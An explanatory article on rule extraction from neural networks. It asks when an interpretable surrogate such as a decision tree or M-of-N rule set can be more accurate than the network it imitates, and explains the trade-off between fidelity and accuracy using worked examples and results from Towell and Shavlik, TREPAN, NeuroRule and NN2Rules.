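# Can an interpretable symbolic surrogate outperform the black-box model it imitates when the truth is a logical rule?

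## What a surrogate is, and what it means for it to beat its model

A symbolic surrogate is a small, readable model, such as a list of if-then rules or a decision tree, that a researcher fits to imitate a larger model whose workings are hard to read. The larger model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a signal. Training on examples sets the weights. Work on extracting rules from networks goes back to the late 1980s. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and describes a burst of activity in the 1990s, a decline, and a recent revival. Most of this work aimed to explain the network, but several groups also noticed that the extracted rules sometimes classified new cases more accurately than the network did. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004)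 cites six studies that observed this.

Suppose a public swimming pool gives free entry to anyone under six, and to anyone over 65 on weekdays. The manager has lost the sign stating this rule but has a few thousand records of past visits, each listing the visitor's age, the day and whether the visitor paid. The manager trains a network on these records to predict payment from age and day. The network is usually right, but it might wrongly predict that 67-year-olds pay on Mondays because the records contain few such visits. A colleague then runs the network on many invented visitors and fits a small decision tree to its predictions. The network is the *teacher*, the tree is the *surrogate*, and the rule on the lost sign is the *target*, meaning the true relation between inputs and answers. If the tree splits visitors at age 65 and between weekdays and weekends, with no separate branch for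 Mondays, it correctly predicts free entry for the 67-year-olds that the network gets wrong.

In most real applications, nobody has the true rule. Researchers instead score both the surrogate and the black-box model against recorded labels, including any clerical errors, for cases they held back from training. They can compare the models with the rule itself only in artificial tasks, where they wrote the rule.

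Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey that also uses the word "teacher", write the fitting of a surrogate as a single optimisation problem. In slightly adapted notation, one picks from a set G of readable models the model g that minimises

L(g, f) + λR(g)

where f is the teacher, L measures how far the answers of g depart from those of f, R measures how complicated g is, and the number λ sets how much imitation one will give up for simplicity. The set G is the *rule language*: all trees of depth five, for instance. The target appears nowhere in this expression. A surrogate fitted in this way has no access to the correct answers except through the teacher, so it can only improve on the teacher by imitating it imperfectly in a helpful direction, and G and R determine which imperfections are possible.

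### What counts as logical form

In its most general form, a rule pairs a condition on a network's inputs with a condition on its outputs, as *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) formally defines it. The simplest kind, a propositional rule, joins true-or-false conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Any such rule can be written as an OR of ANDs, called disjunctive normal form. The pool's rule is already in this form: (under six) OR (over 65 AND weekday).

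Whether a target counts as compact depends partly on the language used to express it. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) uses two of the MONKS problems, which are artificial tasks over 432 imaginary figures that differ in six features, such as head shape, jacket colour and whether they wear a tie. In the first problem, a figure is a monk if its head and body have the same shape or if its jacket is red. This is an OR of four short ANDs, one for each of three shapes and one for the jacket. In the second, a figure is a monk if exactly two of six statements about it are true. Written as an OR of ANDs, this takes 15 rules of six conditions each, one rule for every pair of statements. With counting conditions, it takes a single line: at least two of the six are true, and not at least three. Conditions of the form "at least m of these n" are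 called M-of-N rules, and they recur throughout the older evidence.

A decision tree is a sequence of tests that branches on each result until it reaches an answer. The tests along each path from top to bottom are joined by AND, and the paths that end in "yes" are joined by OR. For inputs that arrive as sequences, the usual logical form is a finite automaton, a device that reads one symbol at a time and keeps track only of which of a fixed number of states it is in. Two states are enough to decide whether a string of digits contains an even number of 1s. Programs are more expressive still. Some of the evidence on surrogates uses algebraic formulas, which are closely related to these logical forms. Symbolic regression is the search for a concise formula that fits data, without fixing its shape beforehand. A formula usually outputs a number rather than a category, so it is judged by the size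 of its error instead of as right or wrong.

### Two ways of extracting a surrogate

One way uses only the teacher's answers; the rule-extraction literature calls such methods pedagogical. The best-known example is TREPAN, presented in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They designed it to overcome a weakness of ordinary tree learners, which divide their training examples at every branch and so choose the lower branches using very little data. At each node, TREPAN generates random inputs that satisfy all the tests above that node and labels them by running the network. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing a test. TREPAN next expands the node with the largest product of the share of cases that reach it and the share of those cases on which the tree and network disagree.

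The other way, called decompositional, is to examine the network's individual units. Towell and Shavlik assumed that each unit is either nearly on or nearly off, so it effectively switches on when its weighted inputs add up to more than a threshold. Their method, MofN, sorts the incoming links into groups of similar weight, averages the weights within each group, and drops groups that make no difference. In their worked example, a unit has four links of weight 1.1 and three of weight 6.1. The four light links together contribute at most 4.4. If the threshold lies between 10.5 and 12.2, one heavy link plus all the light ones falls short, but any two heavy links suffice, so the unit reduces to "at least two of these three". MofN also checks which groups matter for classifying the training examples correctly, and then retrains the thresholds. This uses the original labels a second time, so the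 resulting rules depend partly on the data as well as on the teacher.

More recent work translates networks' internals into richer languages. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 62 tasks with lists of bits and integers. They found that the networks' internal states often fall into tight clusters that stand for bits or integers. They replaced each network with a lookup table over those clusters, then searched for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table. The resulting Python programs solved 32 of the tasks perfectly. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They rewrote the whole network as a program in RASP, a family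 of languages that can simulate a transformer's computations, then intervened on its parts to find a small piece sufficient for the behaviour.

The two ways can overlap. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, build an automaton from two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a given string, which they answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all strings. This is probably intractable to answer exactly, so they compare the automaton with a coarse map of the network's internal states and run the network wherever the two differ.

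### Accuracy, fidelity and the size of the gain

Write h(x) for the correct answer to a case x, f(x) for the teacher's answer and g(x) for the surrogate's. Over a set X of test cases,

accuracy of g = share of cases in X with g(x) = h(x)

fidelity of g = share of cases in X with g(x) = f(x)

and the teacher's accuracy is the share with f(x) = h(x). Zhou gives the first two in the equivalent form of one minus the probability of a mismatch. Both figures belong to the particular set X, and a surrogate that matches its teacher on ordinary cases may match it much less often on unusual ones.

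Every case falls into one of four groups, according to which of the two models gets it right. An invented test with 1,000 yes-or-no cases might come out like this:

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 910 | 10 | 920 |
| Teacher wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The teacher's accuracy is 92% and the surrogate's is 96%. The 910 cases that both get right count equally for each model and cancel when one figure is subtracted from the other, which leaves an identity:

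accuracy of g − accuracy of f = (share where the surrogate alone is right) − (share where the teacher alone is right)

Here that is 5% minus 1%, a gain of 4 points. Fidelity is 94%, because in a yes-or-no task two wrong answers are the same answer, so the 30 shared mistakes count as agreement alongside the 910 shared successes. Now, wherever exactly one model is right, the two must disagree. The share of cases that the surrogate alone gets right can therefore be no larger than the share on which they disagree, and the gain can never exceed 1 minus fidelity. With 94% fidelity the ceiling is 6 points. With 97% it would be 3, and the surrogate would reach it only by being right in every single disagreement. (With more than two possible answers, both models can be wrong in different ways. That lowers fidelity and adds nothing to the gain, so the ceiling still holds but is looser.)

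The two accuracies and the fidelity are also enough to calculate how often each model alone is right. In a yes-or-no task, the surrogate alone is right on half of (1 − fidelity + gain), and the teacher alone on half of (1 − fidelity − gain). One of Craven and Shavlik's tasks shows that low fidelity allows a gain but does not produce one. The task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The network scored 90.6%, the TREPAN tree 87.6%, and fidelity was 85.7%. The tree could have gained up to 14.3 points, but it did 3 points worse than the network. The tree alone was right on between 5 and 6 cases in a hundred, and the network alone on between 8 and 9.

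A surrogate that agrees with its model on every input has exactly the model's accuracy, so it cannot beat the model. If someone raised the fidelity of the surrogate in the table from 94% to 100%, its accuracy would fall to the network's 92%, a conflict that Zhou named the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. The full rule lists in *NN2Rules* (2022) have this limit, as does any formula that restates a network exactly, which is the aim of *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026). That paper describes the "irreducible fidelity gap" of earlier extraction methods as a defect, although a surrogate can improve on its teacher only where the two disagree. A surrogate also cannot beat a perfect teacher. Michaud and colleagues discarded every task on which their networks fell short of 100% accuracy, so their programs could equal the networks on the test cases but never beat them.

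For models that output numbers, *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) uses a general loss in both measures instead of a count of mismatches. If the loss is the absolute difference, the same ceiling applies, because the teacher's average error cannot exceed the surrogate's average error plus the average gap between the two. The ceiling does not hold for squared error. If the teacher is off by 2 and the surrogate is off by 1 in the same direction, their squared errors are 4 and 1, so the surrogate improves on the teacher by 3 even though the squared gap between them is only 1.

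### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Beating the teacher is different from beating a *label-trained baseline*, which is a symbolic model in the same rule language trained on the original labels without a teacher. Craven and Shavlik's test results distinguish the two comparisons. Their baselines are C4.5, a standard tree learner, and ID2-of-3, a tree learner that is closer to TREPAN because it can also use M-of-N tests.

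| Task | Network | TREPAN tree | ID2-of-3 | C4.5 | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 74.6% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 87.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The extracted tree beat both label-trained learners on all four tasks, significantly on all but the promoter task, but it never beat the network. Towell and Shavlik found nearly the reverse on the task of finding splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of its genetic sequence. Their MofN rules made fewer test errors than the network, but the differences among the rules, the network and C4.5 were not statistically significant. The result hints at a gain over the teacher but doesn't demonstrate one over learning from the labels.

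A surrogate can have a high fidelity score without describing the teacher. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, the agreement of answers defined above, from internal fidelity, which researchers can estimate by comparing how the two models rank the inputs by importance. If the pool's records also noted who showed a pensioner's card, the network might rely on the card and the tree on age, and they would still agree about almost every visitor. Agreement on answers can also depend on whether the network is right. Towell and Shavlik's rules matched the network on 93% of the splice-junction training examples, including 95% of those the network got right but only 31% of those it got wrong.

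## The view that extracted rules can correct the network

A trained network can reproduce almost any pattern of answers, including exceptions that follow no sensible rule. A short rule fitted to the network's answers is too simple to include most of these exceptions. Where the exceptions were mistakes, the rule can be more accurate than the network. The argument is strongest when the truth is itself a short rule, because one of the rules available to the researcher is then exactly correct.

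In the swimming pool example, suppose the colleague's rules can use a visitor's age and whether the day is a weekday, but not which weekday. The network wrongly predicts that 67-year-olds pay on Mondays and rightly predicts free entry from Tuesday to Friday. The rules can't treat Monday differently from other weekdays, so the colleague must choose one answer for all five days, and free entry matches the network on four of them. If the rules could specify single days, "over 65, on any weekday except Monday" would match the network on all five, and the surrogate would repeat the mistake.

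### Which mistakes survive the fit

Take a task with yes-or-no answers, and write d(a, b) for the share of cases on which a and b give different answers. The teacher's error rate is then e = d(f, h), and the fidelity of a surrogate g is 1 − d(g, f). Assume that the target h belongs to the rule language, and let g be the rule in that language that is closest to the teacher. Since the fit could have chosen h, the rule it did choose is no further from the teacher than h is:

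d(g, f) ≤ d(h, f) = e

On any case that g gets wrong, either the teacher is wrong too or the teacher and g disagree. The surrogate's error rate is therefore at most the sum of those two shares:

d(g, h) ≤ d(f, h) + d(g, f) ≤ 2e

A surrogate fitted to a teacher with 95% accuracy thus has an accuracy of at least 90%. This bound limits how much the teacher's errors can lower the surrogate's accuracy. The surrogate could still be less accurate than the teacher, so the bound doesn't show that rules correct networks.

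To see when the surrogate improves on the teacher, compare the target with one *rival rule* r at a time, meaning another rule in the language that the fit could choose instead. Where r and h give the same answer, they either both match the teacher or both miss it, so these cases cancel. Where r and h differ, the teacher's answer must equal one of theirs, because only two answers exist, and it equals the target's whenever the teacher is right. This gives

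d(r, f) − d(h, f) = (share where r and h differ and the teacher is right) − (share where r and h differ and the teacher is wrong)

So the rival loses to the target if and only if the teacher is right on more than half of the cases where the two rules differ. If the teacher is right on exactly half of them, the two rules tie.

This condition does not depend on the teacher's overall accuracy. Mistakes on cases where the two rules agree reduce both rules' fit equally, so a surrogate can still recover the target from a rather poor teacher. A surrogate can also learn a rival from a teacher with 99% accuracy, if the rival differs from the target on 1% of cases and the teacher gets exactly those cases wrong. The teacher's mistakes are *scattered* if no rule in the language matches its outputs better than the target does, and *systematic* if they follow a rival rule that a surrogate can learn. Fitting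 the surrogate removes scattered mistakes, unless another rule ties with the target, and keeps systematic ones.

The bound above excludes any rival that differs from the target on more than a share 2e of the cases. If every rival differs by that much, the surrogate must be the target, wherever the mistakes fall. Error-correcting codes rely on the same principle. The sender and receiver agree on a list of messages that differ from one another in many places, and the receiver repairs a garbled message by picking the closest one on the list. A small rule language can serve as such a list.

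Mistakes can also be scattered by chance. Suppose a teacher errs on each case independently with probability 10%, and a rival rule differs from the target rule on 100 cases. The rival can match the teacher's answers better than the target does only if the teacher is wrong on more than 50 of those cases, when about 10 errors are expected. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a count of independent events is likely to stray from its average, puts the probability of this below one in ten trillion. Even with a million such rivals, the chance that any of them matches the teacher better than the target does is below one in ten million. The surrogate would almost certainly be 100% accurate, compared with 90% for the teacher. But a network tends to give similar answers to similar inputs, so its mistakes need not be independent, and their actual distribution has to be measured.

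The proof also assumes that the researcher finds the closest rule, but most tree learners add one test at a time and may miss it. If the rule they find disagrees with the teacher on an additional share s of cases, compared with the closest rule, the bound grows to 2e + s. Under a complexity penalty, such as the term λR in Vidal and Ferry's formula, a rival more complicated than the target must match the teacher on enough additional cases to offset the penalty. A simpler rival can beat the target even when the teacher is right on more than half of the disputed cases.

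### An example with sixteen cases

Four yes-or-no features, A, B, C and D, have 16 possible settings. The setting in which A and B are true and C and D are false is written 1100. The target is "A and B", which is true on 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111. The rule language contains eleven rules: the four single features, the six pairs joined by AND, and "always false". There are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to assign yes or no to the 16 settings, so the language can express only a tiny part of what a network could compute.

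Teacher 1 is wrong on 1100 and 0011. Teacher 2 is wrong on 1100, 1101 and 1010. The table shows the number of settings on which each rule differs from the target and from each teacher.

| Rule | Target | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the target) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| A and C | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A and D | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B and C | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B and D | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| C and D | 6 | 4 | 5 |
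| A | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Always false | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Teacher 1 differs from the target rule on two of the 16 cases and from every other candidate rule on at least four. The surrogate is therefore the target rule, "A and B", and scores 16 out of 16, while the teacher scores 14. The surrogate's fidelity to the teacher is 14/16, so its gain of 2/16 is the largest possible at that fidelity.

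Teacher 2 differs from "A and C" on one setting and from the target, "A and B", on three, so the surrogate fitted to it is "A and C". The two rules differ on 1100, 1101, 1010 and 1011, and Teacher 2 is right only on 1011. The surrogate therefore copies all three of the teacher's mistakes and adds one of its own on 1011. It scores 12 out of 16 against the teacher's 13, but its fidelity of 15/16 is higher than that of the perfect surrogate fitted to Teacher 1.

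Teachers 1 and 2 lead to different outcomes because of which settings they get wrong, not because Teacher 2 makes one more mistake. A teacher that errs on 1100, 0011 and 0000 also makes three mistakes, but the fit still recovers the target because every rival disagrees with this teacher on at least five settings. In this language, every rival differs from the target on at least four settings, so a single mistake never changes the result. Of the 120 possible pairs of mistakes, 88 leave the target as the only closest rule and 32 leave it tied with a rival. With three or more mistakes, a rival can be closer to the teacher than the target is, as happens with Teacher 2.

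### Towell and Shavlik's networks built from textbook rules

The early experiments that supported this view put rules into a network before extracting rules from it. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991) and a longer 1993 paper, Towell and Shavlik worked on promoters and splice junctions, the two DNA tasks described above. A program called KBANN first translated rules from the biological literature into a network, turning their conditions and conclusions into units. It gave large weights to the links that represented a dependency in the rules, and added links with small weights elsewhere so that training could bring in further information. Before training, the network gave exactly the same answers as the rules. Towell and Shavlik then trained it on labelled examples and extracted new rules from it.

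The initial rules were poor classifiers. The promoter data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 bases long. The rules rejected all 106, so their accuracy was 50%. For splice junctions, Towell and Shavlik drew 1,000 examples from a set of 3,190 and started from 21 textbook rules, which classified 61% correctly. These rules also rejected most examples, finding 40% of one kind of boundary and only 3% of the other.

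The initial rules contributed structure by specifying which stretches of the sequence mattered and which intermediate concepts to compute, such as whether a protein could bind at two particular sites ahead of the gene. One initial rule required all six bases of CTTGAC at the site further from the gene. After training, one of the extracted rules required three of five named bases at that site. The extracted rules also left out an entire group of initial rules about the twist of the DNA molecule. EITHER, a program that revises rules directly without a network, dropped the same group, which suggests that the cause was the data rather than the extraction method.

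This starting point limits how far the results generalise. The extraction method assumes that each unit represents roughly the same concept after training as before. Towell and Shavlik wrote in 1991 that randomly initialised networks violate the method's assumptions. Biologists had therefore narrowed the range of possible surrogates before training began.

#### How much better were the rules?

Towell and Shavlik measured accuracy with tenfold cross-validation. They divided the examples into ten parts and held back each part in turn for testing. They repeated this eleven times for the 1991 paper and ten times for the 1993 paper.

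In the introduction to their 1991 paper, Towell and Shavlik describe the rules as "equal or superior to the networks from which they came" on unseen examples. They later call this perhaps their most significant result. In the 1991 abstract, they say only that the rules "closely reproduce" the network's accuracy, and they use this weaker wording again in the 1993 abstract.

The weaker wording fits the data better. In Towell and Shavlik's earliest tests, the rules were more accurate than the networks on both DNA tasks (promoters and splice junctions), with 99% confidence. Towell and Shavlik then changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training examples that do not recur in new cases. The networks improved, the rules stayed about as accurate as before, and the differences were no longer statistically significant on either task. In the 1993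 tests, only the splice-junction rules still made fewer test errors than their networks.

Towell and Shavlik took the disappearance of the rules' advantage as evidence for their explanation of why the rules had outperformed the networks. Networks can express everything that M-of-N rules can, and more, so the rules' advantage had to come from what they left out, most likely the effect of overfitting. The rules also had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than the networks did. Other researchers had found that pruning, the removal of superfluous links from a network, can improve its accuracy on new cases, and Towell and Shavlik describe rule extraction as an extreme form of pruning.

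This explanation is close to the filtering argument, but it weakens the practical case for rules. The early tests partly measured how badly the networks were trained. If better training removes the same mistakes, a researcher who cares only about accuracy can train the network better instead of using a surrogate.

On the promoter task, the rules agreed with the network in the pattern that filtering would produce. On the training examples, they matched the network in 98% of the cases it got right and in only 10% of those it got wrong. The task has two possible answers, so the rules were right whenever they disagreed with a wrong network, and they corrected about nine in ten of its training mistakes. The splice-junction figures given earlier are less favourable. They imply that the network was wrong on only about 3% of its training examples. Out of every 100 training examples, the rules disagreed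 with the network on roughly 2 that it got wrong and 5 that it got right. The rules therefore lost accuracy on the training set and could only make up for this on new cases.

MofN uses the original labels again during extraction, so some of the corrections may have come from them. The proof above doesn't cover these rules, because it concerns a surrogate that learns about the target only through the teacher.

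Towell and Shavlik also tested a simpler extraction method called SUBSET. For each unit, it looks for combinations of incoming links that are enough to switch the unit on, and writes each combination as a rule. It does not group similar weights or discard weak links. SUBSET produced more than 300 rules for each DNA task, and these made significantly more test errors than the networks. Putting the networks into logical form therefore did not correct them. The comparison is not entirely fair to SUBSET, however, because Towell and Shavlik capped the number of rules it could find to keep the search from taking too long.

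On promoters, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than the rules from three methods that never used a network: EITHER, the tree learner C4.5, and LINUS, which gives C4.5 the initial rules as additional features. On splice junctions, C4.5 and LINUS did about as well as MofN. Towell and Shavlik offered two possible reasons for the promoter result. Training a network changes rules in very small steps, which may allow a closer fit than adding or deleting whole conditions. M-of-N rules may also suit DNA, where a protein binds once enough of several possible bonds have formed.

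#### The test on known rules

The artificial MONKS tasks support the filtering argument more directly, because Towell and Shavlik knew the correct rules and could test on all 432 figures. They damaged these rules, for instance by deleting conditions, adding unnecessary ones, or replacing a condition with an unnecessary one. They built a network from the damaged rules, trained it on a small share of the figures, and extracted rules with both MofN and SUBSET. They then enlarged the training set and repeated the process until the network and both rule sets classified every figure correctly, or until they ran out of figures. They measured the smallest training set that the network and each rule set needed, averaged over 25 repetitions.

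MofN reached the target with fewer examples than the network in all but one of the 13 variants that Towell and Shavlik plotted. Whenever MofN had reached the target and the network had not, the network classified all its training examples correctly but got others wrong. Towell and Shavlik attributed these errors to accidental correlations among low-weight links, which MofN removes. On the first task, the extracted rules were identical to the originals in four of the five variants and included some useless conditions in the fifth. On the second, MofN extracted the correct rules in every variant where it learned the task. SUBSET usually needed more examples than the network, and on one variant of the first task it never reached the target.

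Towell and Shavlik damaged the rules of the second task in 15 ways, and in seven of these the network could not learn even its training examples. The 13 plotted variants exclude those seven. In such cases, neither extraction method often recovered the target, perhaps because the damaged starting rule had left the network with mistakes too large or too regular for the fit to remove. The experiment also measured how many examples each model needed, so it does not show how much more accurate the rules were at a given sample size. Within these limits, it shows that rules can correct a network when the target is compact and the network has nearly learned it.

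#### Extraction without textbook rules

Other groups soon tried to do without the initial rules. Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, trained ordinary networks with soft weight-sharing, which clusters the weights during training and so prepares them for M-of-N extraction. The extracted rules generalised better than those of C4.5, a baseline trained on the labels, but this comparison does not show whether they also beat the networks.

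McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky (1991), in *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, made correction part of training. Their network, RuleNet, learned rules for manipulating strings of symbols. At several points during training, they extracted rules from the network and inserted them back into it. RuleNet learned and generalised better than the other networks they compared it with. If extraction removes mistakes, each new round of training starts from a more accurate network. But the comparison cannot isolate that effect, because RuleNet's design may also have helped.

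### NeuroRule and data from known rules

By the mid-1990s, some researchers made a more modest claim for extracted rules. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, Setiono and Liu (1995) reported that their rules preserved the high accuracy of the original networks and were comparable with decision trees. With Lu, they built this approach into NeuroRule, a system for databases (a 2026 system has the same name). In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (2017, the online copy of a 1995 paper) tested the system on synthetic records generated from known rules.

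Each record described an imaginary person by nine attributes, including age, salary, education and the size of a loan. A formula assigned the person to Group A or Group B. In Function 2, for example, people under 40 belong to Group A if they earn between 50,000 and 100,000. For people aged 40 to 59, the range is 75,000 to 125,000, and for people 60 or older, it is 25,000 to 75,000. The formula does not use the other seven attributes. Lu and colleagues generated 1,000 training records and 1,000 test records for each function, with a perturbation factor of 5%.

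NeuroRule begins with a network that is larger than necessary. During training, a penalty pushes small weights towards zero. The system then deletes the links that matter least, retrains the network, and repeats this for as long as accuracy on the training records stays above 90%. For Function 2, this reduced the network from 386 links to 17 and left three units between the inputs and the output. Each unit could take any value from −1 to 1, but the values fell into three clusters for one unit, two for another and three for the last, which made 18 combinations. Lu and colleagues tabulated the network's output for each combination, wrote rules from the clusters to the output and from the inputs to the clusters, and substituted the second set into the first.

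For Function 2, NeuroRule extracted four rules that are equivalent to the original formula. It also recovered Functions 1 and 3 exactly. The table gives the accuracy of the pruned networks and of C4.5 on the eight functions that Lu and colleagues used.

| Function | Test, pruned network | Test, C4.5 | Training, pruned network | Training, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
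| 2 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 89.7% | 90.6% | 94.0% |
| 5 | 93.1% | 94.4% | 90.4% | 96.8% |
| 6 | 90.9% | 91.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| 7 | 91.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| 9 | 90.9% | 91.8% | 90.1% | 94.4% |

On Function 2, the pruned network classified every test record correctly but only 96.3% of the training records. This is probably because the perturbation had moved some training records across a boundary of the formula, so that even the true rule misclassified them. C4.5 scored higher on the training set and lower on the test set. It produced 18 rules, some with conditions on house value and loan size, which have nothing to do with the target. C4.5 had probably fitted some of the perturbed records, while NeuroRule's restrictions prevented it from fitting them.

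Because of these restrictions, the pruned network already scored 100% on the test records for Functions 1 to 3 before rule extraction, so no surrogate could have beaten it. Lu and colleagues mention that the networks' accuracy before pruning was higher than the table shows, but give no separate test results for the unpruned networks. The experiment shows that a researcher can recover the exact target from imperfect data by training a network and extracting rules from it, but it provides no case in which the rules beat that network.

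The comparison with C4.5 is also weaker than Lu and colleagues suggest in their introduction, where they write that the extracted rules usually have a lower error rate than those of tree-based methods. In their table, C4.5 has the higher test accuracy on four functions, the pruned network has it on three, and the two tie on one. Lu and colleagues call the two comparable when they discuss the table.

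The rules NeuroRule extracted for Function 4 are an early example of a surrogate with systematic errors. The target depends on age, salary and education, and the pruned network reached 92.9% accuracy on the test records. The five extracted rules place everyone under 60 with an education level of 2 or more in Group A if they earn between 50,000 and 100,000. This matches the target for people under 40, but from 40 to 59, people at the highest education level, 4, must earn between 75,000 and 125,000 to be in Group A. The rules therefore misclassify a 50-year-old at level 4 with a salary of 60,000. They also miss 30-year-olds at the lowest level who earn 30,000 and belong in Group A. NeuroRule's extraction step aims to preserve the pruned network's behaviour, and mistakes like these are easy to state as rules because they cover whole ranges of age and salary.

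## The view that a better surrogate is a worse explanation

When a surrogate corrects its teacher's mistakes, it misrepresents what the teacher does in those cases. In the swimming pool example, the network charges 67-year-olds on Mondays and the tree lets them in free. A manager who wants to charge people correctly should prefer the tree. An inspector who wants to know whom the network overcharges would wrongly conclude from the tree that the network overcharges nobody over 65.

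### Zhou's argument

In the early 2000s, researchers usually judged extracted rules by four criteria that Andrews and colleagues had proposed in 1995. These were fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility (how many rules and conditions there are) and consistency (whether rules from different training runs classify test cases alike). The criteria gave Zhou no way to choose between two configurations of an extraction algorithm that he and his colleagues had published a year earlier. One configuration gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and the other gave moderate fidelity and high accuracy.

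He argued that the conflict was unavoidable. If a researcher can choose what the rules answer on a test case that the network gets wrong, repeating the network's answer lowers their accuracy, and giving the correct answer lowers their fidelity. When the network is right, the same answer satisfies both measures.

The conflict therefore arises only where the teacher is wrong. By the same reasoning that gave the 2e bound, a surrogate's accuracy and fidelity can never differ by more than the teacher's error rate. If the teacher is 99% accurate, they differ by at most one percentage point, and a researcher who looks only at overall percentages will hardly notice the conflict. But someone who wants to study the teacher's mistakes will face it in every case they examine.

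Zhou's solution was to separate two goals. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the network is only a tool for getting an accurate and readable predictor, so fidelity should play no part in judging the rules. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the researcher wants to understand a particular trained network, and the rules should not be judged on accuracy. Zhou considered the first goal the principal one. For the second, he wrote that higher accuracy than the network's is "not desirable", because such rules "cannot tell us how the trained network actually works". *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* repeats the distinction two decades later and adds that work on extracting rules from tree ensembles has pursued the first goal, comparing accuracy and neglecting fidelity.

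Zhou overstates his claim about the second goal. A surrogate that agrees with its teacher on 94% of cases reveals a good deal about how the teacher handles ordinary cases, even if the surrogate is more accurate. It may reveal less about the teacher's mistakes. The table compares three invented surrogates, each with 94% fidelity to a teacher that gets 80 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong. The first is the surrogate from the earlier example.

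| Accuracy of surrogate | Teacher's mistakes that the surrogate repeats | Mistakes that only the surrogate makes |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 30 of 80 | 10 |
| 92% | 50 of 80 | 30 |
| 88% | 70 of 80 | 50 |

At equal fidelity, the more accurate surrogate hides more of the teacher's mistakes. The least accurate one is not clearly better for an inspector, though, because 50 of its 120 mistakes are not the teacher's and would lead the inspector to look for faults the teacher doesn't have. When fidelity differs, accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the teacher's mistakes a surrogate hides. A surrogate with 99% fidelity that is one percentage point more accurate than this teacher hides only 10 of the 80 mistakes, whereas one with 90% fidelity and the same accuracy as the teacher hides 50.

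### Exact extraction

A researcher can escape the dilemma by reproducing the network completely and giving up any chance of outperforming it. *NN2Rules* does this for networks built from rectified linear units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. All inputs must be categories, so the user first sorts numbers such as age into ranges. Once we know which units are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The algorithm lists the combinations of categories that switch each unit in the first layer on or off, carries the corresponding sums forward to the next layer, and repeats this until each combination leads to a definite yes or no.

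The worked example is a small network that classifies a tomato as ripe or not from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). The algebra reduces the network to the rule that a tomato is ripe if it is red and either medium or big. This rule gives the same answer as the network for all six combinations of colour and size. If small red tomatoes are in fact ripe, the rule misclassifies them because it reproduces the network's error.

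The NN2Rules paper tests its method on four public datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. It compares the full rule list with two inexact surrogates. One is a tree fitted to the network's answers on its training records, a simplified TREPAN without the invented cases. The other is a short list that keeps only the extracted rules that apply to at least one training record. The table omits the full list because it has the network's accuracy and 100% fidelity everywhere.

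| Dataset | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Tree fidelity: all cases | Tree fidelity: network's errors | Short list accuracy | Short list fidelity: all cases | Short list fidelity: network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 85.4% | 84.5% | 94.9% | 85.5% | 85.1% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 64.7% | 65.1% | 93.6% | 90.4% | 65.4% | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.4% | 87.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 53.1% |
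| Car acceptability | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 38.5% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The inexact surrogates beat the network only on the contraception data, and by less than a point. The car data are more troubling for anyone who uses a surrogate to look for faults. The tree agreed with the network on 95.1% of the test cases but on only 38.5% of those that the network got wrong. The sample is small (the percentages fit 5 cases out of 13), but the tree failed to reproduce about eight of the network's 13 mistakes, so someone inspecting it would miss them, and it was still slightly less accurate overall. A surrogate can therefore obscure the network's faults without outperforming it, because its own mistakes can offset the ones it corrects.

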